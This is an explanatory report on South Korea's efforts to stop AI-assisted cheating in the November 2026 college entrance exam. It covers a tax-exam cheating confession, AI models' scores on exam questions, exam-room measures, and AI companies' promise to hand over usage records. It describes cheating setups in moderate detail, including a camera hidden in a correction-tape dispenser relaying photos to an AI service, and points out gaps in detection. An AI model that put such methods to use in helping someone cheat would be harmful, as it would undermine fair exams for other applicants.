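# South Korea's request for technology companies' help against AI cheating in the November 2026 college entrance exam

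## The exam and the cheating scandal that led to the request

On 17 November 2026, two days before South Korea's national college entrance exam, the government announced that global AI companies had agreed to help trace test-takers who used AI to cheat. That evening, President Lee Jae Myung ordered a full check of exam questions uploaded to AI services and a law that would require the companies to hand over such records. The government acted in haste after the top scorer in a different national exam confessed on 15 November to getting his answers from AI, using a hidden camera that the invigilators in front of him had not noticed.

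### The Suneung

South Korea's college entrance exam is called the Suneung in Korean and officially the College Scholastic Ability Test in English. The Korea Institute for Curriculum and Evaluation, a state body, sets it once a year, and about 550,000 people take it on the same day. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (Pyeon, Heo and colleagues, 2025), a study from Chungnam National University, puts the number for November 2025 at 554,174. Each exam is officially named for the academic year for which it selects students, so the November 2025 exam was the 2026 Suneung, and the exam of 19 November 2026 is the 2027 Suneung.

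On 19 November test-takers had to be in their rooms by 8:10. The first paper, Korean, started at 8:40 and lasted 80 minutes. They had 100 minutes for 30 mathematics questions, and English, Korean history and elective subjects filled the rest of the day. The institute publishes the papers while the exam is still going on, and the Korean paper was due on its website at 10:56 (박, 2026, *AI 안경 썼냐"에…리트 만점자 "수능 국어 라이브로 풀어 증명하겠다*). From then on anyone could put the questions to an AI model without cheating, so the exact time of an upload is important to anyone looking for cheats.

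A test-taker who does badly has to wait a year for another attempt, and no other test carries as much weight in university admissions. On exam day in 2025, office workers started late to keep the roads clear, and no aircraft took off or landed during the English listening section. The question writers live in isolation, without phones, from about 40 days before the exam. Lee called the exam "a symbol of fairness and a ladder of opportunity", according to The Korea Times' *Lee calls exam cheating 'grave crime,' proposes 100 million won reward* (2026). University places are limited, so a mark gained by cheating can deprive another applicant of one.

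### The tax accountant's confession

South Korea licenses tax accountants through a two-round national exam, held in April and July in 2026. The top scorer got 159 of the 160 first-round questions right. *난 욕심 안 부리고 9급 합격, 좋긴 하더라"…너도 나도 AI 부정행위 자백?* (김, 2026) reported that he got full marks on the introductory tax law paper, where the average score was 30.18. In the essay round he averaged almost 83, when just under 50 was enough to pass. Some candidates and practising tax accountants argued that nobody could score this high in the time allowed. He denied cheating and told an interviewer that if AI glasses could produce a perfect score, there would be no reason to study.

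On Sunday 15 November he said on a lawyer's YouTube channel that his top score was "not the result of fair effort" and that he had sent the police a written confession, according to The Straits Times' *Top scorer on South Korean tax exam confesses to cheating with AI* (2026). He also admitted to using the same method in the first round of the exam for certified public accountants.

He first said he had photographed the questions with a miniature camera, sent the pictures to an AI tool and read the answers on a smartphone. A fuller description came on 8 December, when the National Tax Service annulled his result and barred him from the exam for five years. The camera was inside a correction-tape dispenser, according to The Korea Times' *NTS invalidates top scorer's tax accountant exam result for cheating* (2026). When he pressed a button on a modified calculator, the pictures went through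 his smartphone to a laptop at his home. Generative AI on the laptop solved the questions, and the answers were sent back to a tiny monitor he had with him.

He did this close to the invigilators. 이 (2026), in *세무사 수석, AI 이용 부정행위 자수⋯감독관 앞에서도 사용했다*, reported that he sat in the middle of the second row in April and the middle of the first in July, with two invigilators in each room. None of the four recalled anything suspicious. As late as 13 November, the Human Resources Development Service of Korea, which runs the exam, said it had found nothing irregular in the exam's administration or the marking data. It had prepared metal detectors and trained invigilators with smart glasses in mind, but he had not used smart glasses. His scores drew suspicion, but the matter was settled only when he confessed.

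By then, online commenters had also accused someone with a perfect score on July's law school admission test of using a smart device. The test-taker denied it and offered to solve the Suneung's Korean paper in a live broadcast on exam day. After the tax accountant's confession, another allegation spread that the law school test-taker had used AI in the November 2025 Suneung. The person denied that too, and *수능, AI에 진작 뚫렸나... 시험 이틀 앞두고 충격받은 수험생·학부모* (채, 2026) noted that no objective evidence of cheating had emerged by 17 November. An anonymous poster claimed to have got into medical school by wearing a shirt with a button camera at the November 2023 Suneung. Another commenter boasted of passing a civil service exam with an electronic device and then lending it to three acquaintances. Nobody has verified either story. The confirmed cases were four instances of cheating with smart glasses, which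 schools caught in middle and high school exams during 2026.

### Whether AI could answer the questions

The best evidence from before the 2026 exam comes from the Chungnam study. On 13 November 2025, Pyeon and colleagues transcribed all 46 mathematics questions and started testing within two hours of the exam paper's publication. They tested only models released before that day, so none could have been trained on the questions. Students answer 22 common questions and eight from one of three electives, but the models answered the questions for all three. The team tested 24 models, with instructions in Korean and in English. Models that could read images got each question in three forms: as typed text, as an image of the printed question, and as text with the diagram attached.

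OpenAI's GPT-5 Codex got every question right in four of the six combinations of format and language, including images with Korean instructions. The plain GPT-5 did so in one combination, and no other model did so in any. With Korean instructions, the models' results varied widely, especially on images.

| Model (November 2025) | Score from typed text | Score from images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Codex | 100 | 100 |
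| Grok 4 | 97.8 | 52.2 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 95.7 | cannot read images |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.3 | 93.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 80.4 | 71.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.7 | 43.5 |

Pyeon and colleagues describe these scores as exam points scaled to 100, but the figures match the percentage of the 46 questions that each model answered correctly (44 out of 46 is 95.7 per cent). A score below 100 is therefore not quite the mark a student would have received, though 100 is a full score on either measure.

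Time was not much of an obstacle. The team put the fair allowance for 46 questions at 152 minutes, and GPT-5 Codex, working through them one at a time, needed 72 minutes for the typed questions and about two hours for the images. A cheat would have worse images, because the study used clean crops from the official file, while photos taken through a lens in a correction-tape dispenser could be angled or blurred as the hand moves. The results also give a reason to doubt the anonymous story about November 2023, since several leading models still got a fifth or more of the mathematics questions wrong two years after that exam.

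By November 2026, AI models could clearly do well on the Suneung. A university student who tests models on the exam every year gave them the new papers as soon as the questions and answers were out. 이 (2026), in *AI로 수능 풀었더니…GPT·제미나이 '만점', 한국 모델은*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon both scored 450 out of 450. The best Korean model, from LG AI Research, scored 414.7. None of the models had a search engine or calculator. The models received the questions as typed text and the figures as separate images. The test was unofficial and run by one person, and the settings differed between models.

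A newspaper reporter ran a test closer to ordinary use, uploading the exam files with a one-line request. Jung (2026), in *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, found that a paid version of Claude answered all 74 English reading and mathematics questions correctly, in under five minutes by the model's own estimate. The free version of ChatGPT answered all 28 English questions correctly in about ten seconds, but only 32 of the 46 mathematics questions.

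김 (2026), in *'수학 6~7등급' 유명 유튜버, AI 안경 쓰고 수능 풀었더니⋯충격적 결과*, reported a rough test of AI glasses. A popular YouTuber who said he had been poor at mathematics in school wore a 900,000-won pair, photographed a past Suneung mathematics paper and got 25 of the 30 questions right in about 51 minutes. Past papers are easier for a model than new ones because the answers are already online, and no invigilator was watching him.

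### Four days to prepare

On the day of the confession, the presidential office ordered a review of suspected AI cheating across all national qualification exams and a device check for every Suneung test-taker. On 16 November, Prime Minister Han Seong-sook convened the ministries and set up an interagency emergency response team for the Suneung. *PM vows to mobilize all national capabilities to prevent AI cheating* (The Korea Herald, 2026) reports that she wanted both preventive and follow-up measures, and told officials to use objective data to investigate any "abnormal signs" after the exam. *수능 스마트기기 전면 차단...정부 'AI 커닝' 종합대책 착수, '늑장조치' 비판* (서 and 정, 2026) describes a more specific plan for the qualification exams, under which police would look up the exam-day communications of people with unusually high scores. Critics said the government had been slow to act on several cases of AI cheating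 in qualification exams that had come to light earlier.

Jang Dong-hyeok, leader of the opposition People Power Party, said the government should consider postponing the Suneung if it had no sure way to reassure test-takers. Education minister Choi Kyo-jin told a parliamentary committee on 16 November that a delay could cause greater confusion. His deputy, Choi Eun-ok, explained the reasoning more fully to journalists the next day, in an exchange reproduced in *수능 시험장 전파 차단 불가능⋯스마트폰 원천 분리* (안 and 서, 2026). The deputy minister said the ministry had considered postponement, but the question-setters had finished and were still in isolation, the papers had almost reached the schools, and a delay could last one or two weeks at most. Any better measures the ministry could devise in that time, by this reasoning, would not make up for the disruption to students and university admissions.

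The ministry was probably right on the narrow point, because the government did not expect to introduce radio-wave detectors and thermal cameras until the 2027 exam, and the legal limits on searches and signal jamming would not have changed in two weeks. That does not rebut the complaint that the ministry should have started sooner. The education minister conceded that the response could not be perfect.

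Ministers set out the exam-room measures at the 17 November briefing in Seoul. Test-takers would hand in phones and other smart devices and leave their bags in the corridor. In the half hour before the first paper, invigilators would inspect glasses and belongings and put stickers over clothes buttons that might hide a lens. Each of the 1,312 test sites would have at least one person assigned to spot smart glasses. Refusing to take glasses off would count as cheating, which carried a 10-year ban from the exam. Invigilators would use metal detectors only in suspicious cases, because the ministry understood that it needed a legal basis to search bags and bodies. Between 8:25 and 8:30 the government would send a top-grade emergency alert, which users cannot block, to expose hidden phones. This check would miss a phone that was off at 8:30 and on again at 9:00. The plan also covered Wi-Fi.

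Accounts of the Wi-Fi measure differ. The Korea Times listed the blocking of networks inside and near test sites. At the briefing, Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister who heads the Ministry of Science and ICT, said that preparations for school, public and neighbouring networks were complete. But he said the authorities could not fully block personal networks, such as pocket routers, and would check connection logs instead. Even with Wi-Fi cut, a phone can still use LTE or 5G and share its connection with other devices. Jamming would block mobile data too, but 채 reported that the law reserves jammers for purposes such as protecting the president, national security and counter-terrorism. Bae called blocking the airwaves technically impossible, but the law seems to be the firmer obstacle, since allowing jammers for some purposes implies that they work.

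### Why the AI companies came into it

Because mobile data was still available, a phone could send a photograph of a question out of the exam room. The strongest AI models are far too large to run on a phone, so the photograph usually travels over a mobile network to servers that an AI company runs or rents, and the answer returns the same way. When a journalist asked whether foreign companies would supply records to Korean investigators, Bae likewise said that the image goes to the cloud for analysis.

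The trip leaves records with both the telecom carrier and the AI company. The carrier's communications records cover such things as the time of a connection and the numbers involved, but not its content. The AI company's AI usage records cover whatever it stores about the use of its service, such as the account, the time, the uploaded images, the questions and the answers. Communications records might show that a test-taker's phone was active at 9:15, but an investigator would need the AI usage records to learn that it was sending question 12 of the Korean paper. For the most capable models, a handful of mostly foreign companies hold those records.

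On-device AI is the exception, because the model runs on the user's own device and no outside company needs to hold a record of its use. This was already feasible for some of the exam in 2025. In the Chungnam test, gpt-oss-20B, a small model that anyone can download, scored 95.7 in mathematics, though someone would first have had to turn the photographs into text. The tax accountant's case may have been an example, since "generative AI on the laptop" could mean either a model running on the laptop or a company's online service. An AI company would have something to hand over only if he used its service. Either way, his phone had to connect to the laptop from the exam room, and a carrier could have a record of that connection.

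## What was asked on 17 November, of whom, and what was agreed

The companies' promise was public several hours before President Lee commented on it. At 15:09 on 17 November, 안세준 (2026) reported in a one-line news flash, *정부, 글로벌 빅테크와 협력⋯시험지 AI 정답 확인 의혹 사후조사*, that the government was working with global technology companies to investigate, after the exam, suspected cases of checking answers with AI. The Manila meeting was due to start at 19:30 Korean time. Lee then gave orders that went well beyond the voluntary and rather loose promise ministers had announced.

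### The afternoon briefing

Han opened the 17 November briefing with a prepared address. Most of it dealt with the exam rooms, including 8,400 extra staff on top of about 75,000 invigilators. Only one sentence concerned the AI companies, and 문장원 (2026) quotes it in *李, 필리핀 현지서 '수능 비상 점검' 화상 회의 주재*. It said that if someone was suspected of breaking the law, for example by photographing the exam paper and checking the answers with AI, there would be active cooperation with inquiries after the exam and with requests for a criminal investigation. The Korean sentence does not say who would cooperate, but Bae's answers afterwards make clear that Han meant the companies.

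In this version the promise depended on a suspected offence and a request. The first condition was easy to meet, because Han said in the same address that the government would report serious cheating, including any use of smart devices, as obstruction of official duties by deception, a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. She did not say what the companies would hand over.

The 10-year exam ban mentioned in the same address was not yet law either. Under the existing rules, a test-taker caught using a device had their current exam voided and was barred from the following year's. Han said the government would immediately ask the National Assembly for a longer ban that would also apply retroactively to cheating in this year's exam.

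Bae gave more detail in answer to journalists' questions, in an exchange that 안 and 서 reproduce. He said that the companies had agreed to cooperate actively for this Suneung only, and that the cooperation covered communications records as well as whether someone had used AI. One journalist asked why the government did not have the companies stop their AI from solving exam questions. Bae said a special filter for South Korea would not be easy, and pointed again to the records, which would still exist after the exam. He added that the two sides had not completely agreed on everything, but that the companies would cooperate actively when the government asked.

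Bae said the government first identifies a cheat, then requests the relevant records, which the companies supply (홍지후, 2026, *몰래 써도 흔적 남는다…"수능 부정행위 통신기록 끝까지 추적"*).

His mention of communications records is odd, because an AI company cannot hand over a carrier's logs. He may have meant an AI service's own connection data, such as login times and IP addresses. Or he may have combined two separate requests, since he also said the authorities would check communications records if a test-taker had used a carrier's network.

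The promise was for "this Suneung only", so it left out past Suneungs, the tax accountants' exam that had started the scandal, and every other qualification exam that the presidential office had put under review two days earlier. By 22 November the government had extended its inquiries to the November 2025 Suneung, as 손지혜 (2026) reported in *수능 끝나도 AI 부정행위 추적 계속…지난해 수능까지 조사 확대*. The promise, as Bae described it, would not cover a police request for AI usage records from that exam.

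At the end of the briefing, Han said the government had reviewed the technical options with telecom carriers and overseas platforms. She said that the whole country uses these services and that the parties had taken different positions on applying measures immediately, which resulted in the published plan. She did not say who had objected or to what. She added that the overseas platforms had agreed to cooperate actively, that discussions at head-office level were under way, and that the government would keep looking for stronger measures to request.

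The remark about head offices suggests that the promise had come through the companies' Korean offices, and that the people abroad who control the records were still considering it. This would fit with Bae's admission that some points were still open. Two days was a short time to agree with several foreign companies on what counts as a valid request, who may send one and how quickly the companies must answer. Neither minister mentioned such terms in the remarks quoted from the briefing.

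Industry comments from the previous day help explain why the companies could accept this request more easily than others. 최 (2026), in *[AI 커닝 파장] 연이은 부정행위 AI업계도 '난감'..."커닝 차단 기능, 현실적으로 어려워*, quoted several unnamed people at AI companies. One objected to anything that required a service to monitor its users' inputs in real time, because this would amount to constant collection and surveillance of personal information. A request for one suspect's records after the exam avoids that objection. The people quoted mostly suggested physical security measures, such as airport-style checks at the door and cutting off radio signals in exam rooms. They may not have worked for any of the four companies, so their comments show the industry's concerns but not what was said in the talks.

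### Lee's orders from Manila

Lee was in the Philippines for a summit of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. His office had already set up its own task force on high-tech cheating in the Suneung, with all staff on emergency duty until exam day, and planned to keep it running afterwards to work on longer-term reform of national exams. Lee's chief of staff, Im Kwang-hyun, attended the evening video meeting with Han, Bae, education minister Choi Kyo-jin and interior minister Yun Ho-jung.

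*李, AI 부정에 "처벌 수위 지금까지와 차원이 달라…반드시 잡는다"* (김다운, 2026) lists no company among the meeting's participants, and the remarks it quotes from the meeting are instructions to officials. Lee told them to make sure the policy Han had announced that afternoon worked in practice, and to fix any gaps at once. His demands on the companies were therefore orders for his ministers to carry out, not direct appeals.

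President Lee gave two orders. *[종합]李대통령 "수능 중 문제지 촬영해 AI에 올린 사례 전수조사"…신고 포상 1억 검토* (김미경, 2026) reports that he called for a full check of cases in which someone photographed the exam paper during the exam and uploaded the image to AI. 김다운 quotes slightly softer wording, in which he told officials to look thoroughly into any possible cheating, even if that took a full check. His second order was to pursue a law that would require big technology companies to submit records, for future national qualification exams as well as the Suneung.

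A full check is a much larger request than the one Bae had described. Under Bae's version, investigators might catch someone with smart glasses and ask a company what that person's account had done during the mathematics paper. A full check starts without a suspect, so the company would have to search everything its users in South Korea uploaded during the exam for images of the questions, then tell the government whose accounts they came from. Most of the people whose uploads it searched would have nothing to do with the exam.

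The industry sources 최 quoted thought such a comparison was possible if the exam authority supplied the questions. They warned that it would be less accurate when a user photographed only part of a page or read a question aloud. Nothing Bae said that afternoon amounted to an agreement to run one.

박은비 (2026), in *"시험장 빠져나가면 끝? AI 기록은 안 지워진다"…AI커닝 사후 추적 칼 빼든 정부*, reported on 19 November that the government did not intend to look through every test-taker's AI usage records at once. An inquiry would begin with a tip-off, an unusual result or some other specific ground for suspicion. This is Bae's approach, although the same article describes the companies' help as a follow-up to Lee's call for a full check. The government apparently never explained how this approach fitted with that call. "Full check" could mean following up every suspicious case, but Lee's words, as 김미경 reports them, are about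 uploads.

The government acted quickly on the order for a law. On 18 November, after a meeting between the government and the ruling Democratic Party, Im Seong-geun, head of the Office for Government Policy Coordination, said the government would actively pursue a requirement for AI companies to submit such cases on request. The speed is easier to understand given that the companies had offered their help for only one exam, and Lee had told the Manila meeting that the problem would come back next year and the year after.

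박은비 dates the Manila meeting to 18 November, but this must be a mistake, since 김다운 and 김미경 had both published reports of it online before 10 p.m. on the 17th.

### The reward

Lee also told officials at the meeting to look into a reward of at least 100 million won for reporting cheats who used advanced electronic equipment, according to 서울신문's *李대통령 “수능 부정 신고 1억 이상 포상 검토”…빅테크 자료 제출 의무화 추진* (2026). He asked for additional emergency alerts, which could help detect phones that the morning alert missed.

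Lee was more definite about the reward that evening. In a post on X after the meeting, he wrote that the government planned to pay more than 100 million won, about $75,000, for each report that proved correct, according to The Korea Times. He urged would-be cheats to give up: "Do not ruin your life by needlessly gambling on a stroke of luck." In another post on X, quoted by 박은비, he warned that asking AI for answers and submitting them is obstruction of official duties or of business and can bring up to five years in prison.

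The reward matters to the companies' promise because they will help only when the government has a suspect to ask about. Invigilators missed the tax accountant, and if they also catch few cheats in the Suneung, tip-offs could identify suspects instead. Han had announced that the education ministry's website would keep accepting them after the exam. The people who know most about a high-tech cheat are likely to be friends, accomplices or the sellers of the equipment. A reward of this size might persuade some of them to talk, but an accomplice would also want to know whether reporting meant confessing to a crime, which the quoted parts of Lee's post do not address.

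### Which four companies

Two officials put the number of companies at four. 윤홍집 (2026), in *부정행위 끝까지 추적… 입증 한계·AI 기업 협조가 변수*, reported on 19 November that Bae had mentioned four global technology companies at the briefing. On 18 November Park Sung-joon, the Democratic Party's chief spokesman, told reporters that he understood there were four large companies and that they were cooperating actively. He described them only as the four one would normally expect.

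Neither of them named the companies in the remarks these articles quote, and Park's hint is ambiguous. "Big tech" may suggest Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Amazon, while "AI service" probably suggests OpenAI (ChatGPT) first, then Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude). Google is the only company certain to be on both lists.

The press coverage doesn't establish which companies agreed, either. 박은비 wrote of the government getting help from companies "such as Google or OpenAI". 윤홍집 discussed the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude while asking whether they would really hand anything over. 이데일리's *챗GPT로 수능 풀면 사후 적발?* (2026) put ChatGPT in its headline but attributed the promise to global AI companies in general. Journalists tend to mention services their readers know, so these names are examples and not a list of members, and even if all three companies had signed up, a fourth would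 still be unidentified.

Google is therefore the safest guess. OpenAI is a good second guess, because a plan to trace AI cheating would be clearly incomplete without ChatGPT. The other two could be Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, xAI or another company, and none of these is much more likely than the rest.

The names of the four companies would show how much of the market the promise covered, because a student can cheat with any service. 윤홍집 reported that Chinese AI services were apparently not among the government's partners. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, did well on typed questions in the Chungnam test, but the government could get its records only if xAI was one of the four. Many smaller apps send their users' questions to a large company's model, and that company may see only the app developer's account, not the student's. If a student cheated with such an app, the government might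 need the developer's help too.

It would also be useful to have the promise in the companies' own words, because the reports by 윤홍집, 박은비, 안 and 서, and 이데일리 all take it from government or ruling-party officials, who had good reason to make it sound strong two days before the exam. Large technology companies routinely respond to legal requests for user data from police and courts, and "We will cooperate actively when asked" could describe that routine as well as a special arrangement for the Suneung. 윤홍집 pointed out that a company willing to cooperate will not necessarily volunteer a particular user's conversations without a warrant or other proper procedure. If the promise meant only that routine, the companies conceded very little on 17 November, apart perhaps from a contact person and a quicker reply.

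### Social media platforms and Korean companies

The authorities also had a problem with social media, where posts about cheating equipment were easy to find. 박서린 (2026), in *수능 앞두고 SNS엔 'AI 컨닝법' 돌아…플랫폼 대응은*, described posts on the day before the exam that showed miniature cameras like the tax accountant's, explained how to use them, and identified the supposed supplier and its chat room. At the briefing, acting police chief Kim Jong-cheol had said that cyber units across the country were working around the clock on posts by people who confessed to cheating or said they would cheat. The police were having some posts deleted or blocked and would investigate others.

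Three platforms explained their rules to 박서린. Naver, South Korea's largest search company, said that guides to cheating with AI could fall under its ban on information that helps people commit crimes. It said it monitored such posts and removed them or hid them from search results when users reported them. Google's YouTube bans instructions for academic cheating, including in comments, live streams and links, but may make exceptions for educational or documentary material. TikTok said it looked at the content and context of each post and took down those that broke its guidelines.

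The state body that reviews online content planned a narrower review on exam day, covering listings that openly sold disguised cameras and wireless equipment as a set for cheating. It had no specific standard for posts about AI cheating. The government had secured a promise about records from global companies, but an official at the review body told 박서린 that it had not yet asked overseas technology companies to regulate themselves on such posts.

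Naver responded as a host of users' posts. It also makes AI models, but Han and Bae spoke only of "global" and "overseas" companies when describing the promise. In the remarks quoted, they did not mention Korean AI services, homework apps or makers of smart glasses. That does not rule out a private approach to any of them.

A day before the briefing, a source in the AI industry suggested to 최 a longer-term approach that would involve many more parties than the four companies. The source said exam authorities should decide which devices to allow and make the final ruling on cheating. Device makers should provide ways to check or restrict filming, recording and outside connections, and AI companies should limit their answers within a scope agreed with the exam authorities.

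### The agreement reported on 20 November

The day after the exam, the cooperation seemed to have become more formal. 정호원 (2026), in *수능 끝났지만 ‘AI 부정행위’ 조사는 이제부터…빅테크 기록 들여다본다*, reported that the science ministry was understood to have concluded an agreement with global technology companies to share information afterwards to trace AI cheating. The report's word for the agreement, *hyeopyak*, suggests something more definite than a promise to help. But the report gave no source, date, signatories or terms for it. Asked how the follow-up was going, a ministry official said there was nothing to add to the official announcements.

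Han's comment about head-office discussions makes a new agreement plausible, and the companies could have settled the open points between 17 and 20 November. It is just as possible that somebody overstated the existing promise. The rest of the article slightly supports the second explanation. It says the ministries were still discussing how to find signs of cheating in AI usage and communications records, and it relies on the 17 November briefing for what the companies had promised. A signed agreement would normally have settled some of this, and a ministry under pressure to reassure the public would have had good reason to announce one.

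On the same day, Lee also told his senior secretaries that the authorities should use the AI companies' cooperation to pursue suspected cases to the end. Two days later the government said it would work with AI companies to investigate uploads of the exam paper during exam hours, which is close to what Lee had ordered in Manila. 손지혜 reported that plan without mentioning an agreement or the companies' consent to such a search. Until a signatory or the text of an agreement appears, the voluntary promise of 17 November is the firmest evidence of what the companies accepted.

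| Party | Request | Answer | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four companies, unnamed | Provide records of AI use in this Suneung once the government has a suspect | Would cooperate actively, with some points still open | Bae, in 안 and 서; the number four also from Park, in 박은비 |
| AI companies in general | Help with a full check of exam images uploaded during exam hours | No answer reported; the government said on 22 November that it would investigate with their cooperation | Lee's order to officials, in 김미경; the later plan, in 손지혜 |
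| Global technology companies, unnamed | Share information after the exam | Reportedly concluded an agreement, which the science ministry did not confirm | Unattributed, in 정호원 |
| Telecom carriers and overseas platforms | Consider technical measures for immediate use | Positions differed; the platforms' head offices were still in talks | Han, in 안 and 서 |
| Chinese AI services | Apparently none | None reported | Unattributed, in 윤홍집 |
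| Naver, YouTube and TikTok | Deal with posts that promote cheating | Pointed to their existing rules on removing such posts | The platforms, in 박서린 |

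## The government's case for tracing AI use after the exam

The companies' promise would be useful only if their records could expose a cheat whom the invigilators had missed. Lee and Bae both argued on 17 November that the records could do this. Their combined argument was that cloud AI leaves records that outlast the exam, that investigators can check a suspect against them, and that people who know this are less likely to cheat.

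### The argument for post-exam tracing

Lee told the Manila meeting that the authorities could find all the cheats because they were using advanced electronics and "the records all remain as data", as 김다운 quotes him. Unlike a whispered answer, a photograph sent to a cloud AI service leaves traces with the carrier and the AI company, and the cheat cannot erase the carrier's records. Bae made the same point about mobile networks. 채석원 (2026), in *[수능 D-2] 정부 "그 기록까지 뒤져서 AI 커닝 끝까지 추적"*, reported Bae's promise that the authorities would respond in real time, analyse the records afterwards and "find them to the end".

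Tracing has another advantage, which neither of them mentioned. Invigilators have to spot a camera that could be hidden in a pair of glasses, a shirt button or a correction-tape dispenser, but an AI company receives much the same image wherever the camera is hidden. Choi Byung-ho, a professor at Korea University's AI research institute, told 최 that cheats combine a camera, a phone that relays the pictures and an outside AI service, so stopping any one device would not work. He recommended improving exam-room controls by checking glasses at the door, marking them to prevent a later swap, and adding invigilators. But his description also suggests why the government would want to look for evidence at the AI service.

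The records also give investigators more time. An invigilator has 80 minutes to notice cheating during the Korean paper, but an investigator can examine a stored upload weeks later. 임윤지 (2026) pointed out in *'AI 부정행위' 불안 속 수능…현장단속서 사후추적까지 李정부 대응 시험대* that the tax accountant's cheating came to light only after the results were out. The Suneung could easily lead to similar accusations once scores are released, and the government needs a way to settle them.

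Question papers could provide some of the evidence. Schools that host the Suneung must keep every paper for a year, and no rule sets a deadline for destroying them after that, according to 김효진 (2026) in *과거 수능 부정행위도 '추적 조사'⋯시험지 남아있다면 가능*. Mathematics papers are especially useful because test-takers do their working on them. Correct answers to hard questions with no working would be a reason to investigate further, though not proof of cheating. An education ministry official said the ministry could use a suspect's old papers as evidence if a tip-off was credible. The AI usage records may not last as long, since companies differ in what they keep and for how long.

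"If we can identify the cheat", Bae said in remarks that 정호원 quotes, the authorities could review the relevant records and act on them. This claim is modest and believable. It is hard to convict or clear someone on a suspiciously high score alone, as the tax accountant's case showed before he confessed. A record of the question arriving at an AI service from the suspect's account would be much better evidence. Tracing also requires nothing of honest test-takers on exam day, unlike metal detectors and stickers on buttons.

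Lee wanted to prevent cheating as well as punish it, so he told officials to explain to the public that the records remain and that cheats "will certainly be caught". 채석원 reported that universities would cancel the admission of first-year students caught later, and expel enrolled students who had cheated when retaking the Suneung. Compensating applicants who had lost places to cheats would be harder, particularly if the cheating was discovered after term had started.

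### How investigators would trace a cheat

정호원's article of 20 November has the fullest account of the method, but it mixes announced plans with ideas under discussion and the reporter's own expectations. With the plan the government described two days later, the steps are roughly these:

1. **Find suspects.** Dedicated invigilators recorded and stored Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals at the test sites, and the ministries would analyse them for suspicious cases. 손지혜 attributes this step to the government. 정호원 expected investigators to begin with test-takers caught using electronic devices and those whose communications records looked suspicious. 박은비 adds tip-offs and unusual marks.
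2. **Look for exam questions in uploads.** The government said it would work with AI companies to investigate uploads of the exam paper during exam hours. 정호원 reports that the main material would be image uploads and requests to solve problems. Officials did not explain how the companies would do the matching.
3. **Compare the time, the account and the connection data.** If an upload matched a real question, investigators would use these details to work out who sent it and how. 정호원 describes this as a method under discussion, not an announced procedure.
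4. **Add carrier and Wi-Fi records.** Bae announced this himself at the 17 November briefing. 채석원 reports that the government would also work with carriers to analyse the communications records of suspicious phone numbers.
5. **Send suspicious cases to the police.** The government said it would do so quickly.

Officials did not make clear whether they would identify suspects before searching uploads or search uploads to find suspects. As Bae described it, the companies' promise covered only suspects the government had already identified, so an investigation that started by searching uploads for the exam questions would need more help than they had promised.

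The signal recordings are a sensible place to start because they do not depend on anyone noticing a camera, but they are rather crude. Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals pass through walls, so a recording might pick up a teacher's laptop or a phone in the flat next door. Many phones also change the hardware address they broadcast to prevent tracking. A strong, repeated signal outside one classroom could narrow the search to that room, but investigators would still need other evidence to identify a person. The authorities also planned to use signals during the exam. According to 홍지후, Bae said the authorities could see in real time whether a device had Wi-Fi or mobile data switched on, so that invigilators could respond.

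Wi-Fi connection records could help trace phones without SIM cards. Such a phone has no mobile subscription, so a carrier cannot look up its number, but it can still reach an AI service over Wi-Fi. If it used the school's network, the school's equipment might have a log of the connection. If it used a pocket router, the carrier would see the router's subscription, which could be in somebody else's name.

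### An example: a photograph at 09:10

The following case is invented. At 09:10 on 19 November, half an hour into the Korean paper, a test-taker photographs a reading question with a camera hidden in a pen. The pen sends the picture over Bluetooth to a phone strapped under the test-taker's trouser leg. The test-taker switched the phone on after the emergency alert, and it now uploads the picture over LTE to a cloud AI service. Within a minute, a tiny earpiece reads out the answer, option 4, without anyone else in the room noticing.

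Two weeks later, a friend reports the test-taker. Police get court permission to see the phone number's communications records and find a data connection through the base station nearest the school at 09:10. The AI company then checks the test-taker's account and finds an image of the question, uploaded at the same time, and the AI's answer. The test-taker marked the same answer, option 4, though a single match on a multiple-choice question is weak evidence by itself.

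Each party in this story has a different part of the evidence:

| Source | What it could hold about 09:10 | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| The phone | The photograph, the conversation with the AI service and the Bluetooth pairing with the pen, unless the owner deletes them or gets rid of the phone | Proof that the owner was the person using it |
| The carrier | The date, start and end of the connection, internet log records and the location of the base station | The picture, the question and the answer |
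| A Wi-Fi access point | Nothing here, because the phone used LTE; otherwise perhaps the device's hardware address and the time it connected | The picture and the answer, and usually the user's name |
| The AI company | The account, the upload time, the image and the answer, depending on what it keeps | Proof of who was holding the phone |

The carrier's row follows the legal definition of communications records that 채석원 gives, which covers internet log records and base-station locations as well as calls. A carrier could therefore help place the phone near the school and show that it was online. The AI company's row is less certain because 윤홍집 reports only that such a company may be able to see a user's questions and the AI's answers, depending on its retention policy.

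If the test-taker had used on-device AI, the AI company would have no record of it and the carrier might not either, so investigators would need the phone itself.

The upload time matters because the questions were secret only until their official publication. The institute that sets the exam releases each period's questions and answers once test-takers with severe visual impairments finish it, as 김희은 (2026) explains in *2027학년도 수능 정답…언제 어디서?*. These test-takers have extra time, so the Korean paper was published at 10:56, 136 minutes after the start, or 1.7 times the usual 80 minutes.

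At 09:10, the question was still secret for another hour and 46 minutes. Only test-takers, exam staff and perhaps someone they had passed it to could have photographed it. No study book contained the new questions yet, which answers one of the AI industry's objections to spotting cheats. An industry source told 최 that a service cannot easily tell a cheat from a student revising, because the same question can appear in collections of past papers and in study materials. That is true of old questions. A poem or other reading passage might already be in a textbook, so the match would have to include the wording of the question.

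An identical upload at 11:15 would prove almost nothing, since teachers, parents and journalists were free to try the paper on an AI model by then. Uploads between 10:00 and 10:56 are harder to interpret, because most test-takers had finished the Korean paper and could no longer use an answer, but the questions were not yet public. An upload at 10:30 would suggest a hidden phone or a leak by staff, and it could still help a test-taker who had extra time.

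Investigators would also have to convert timestamps from different sources to the same time zone. A foreign company may keep its logs in Coordinated Universal Time, in which 09:10 in Seoul appears as 00:10. A conversion error could make an upload from before or after the exam appear to have happened during it, or the reverse.

The same approach could work for the November 2025 exam if the companies still had the records. Financial News' *The Decisive Day* (2025) gives the same 8:40 start for most test-takers that year, again with Korean first.

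### Whether the threat would deter cheats

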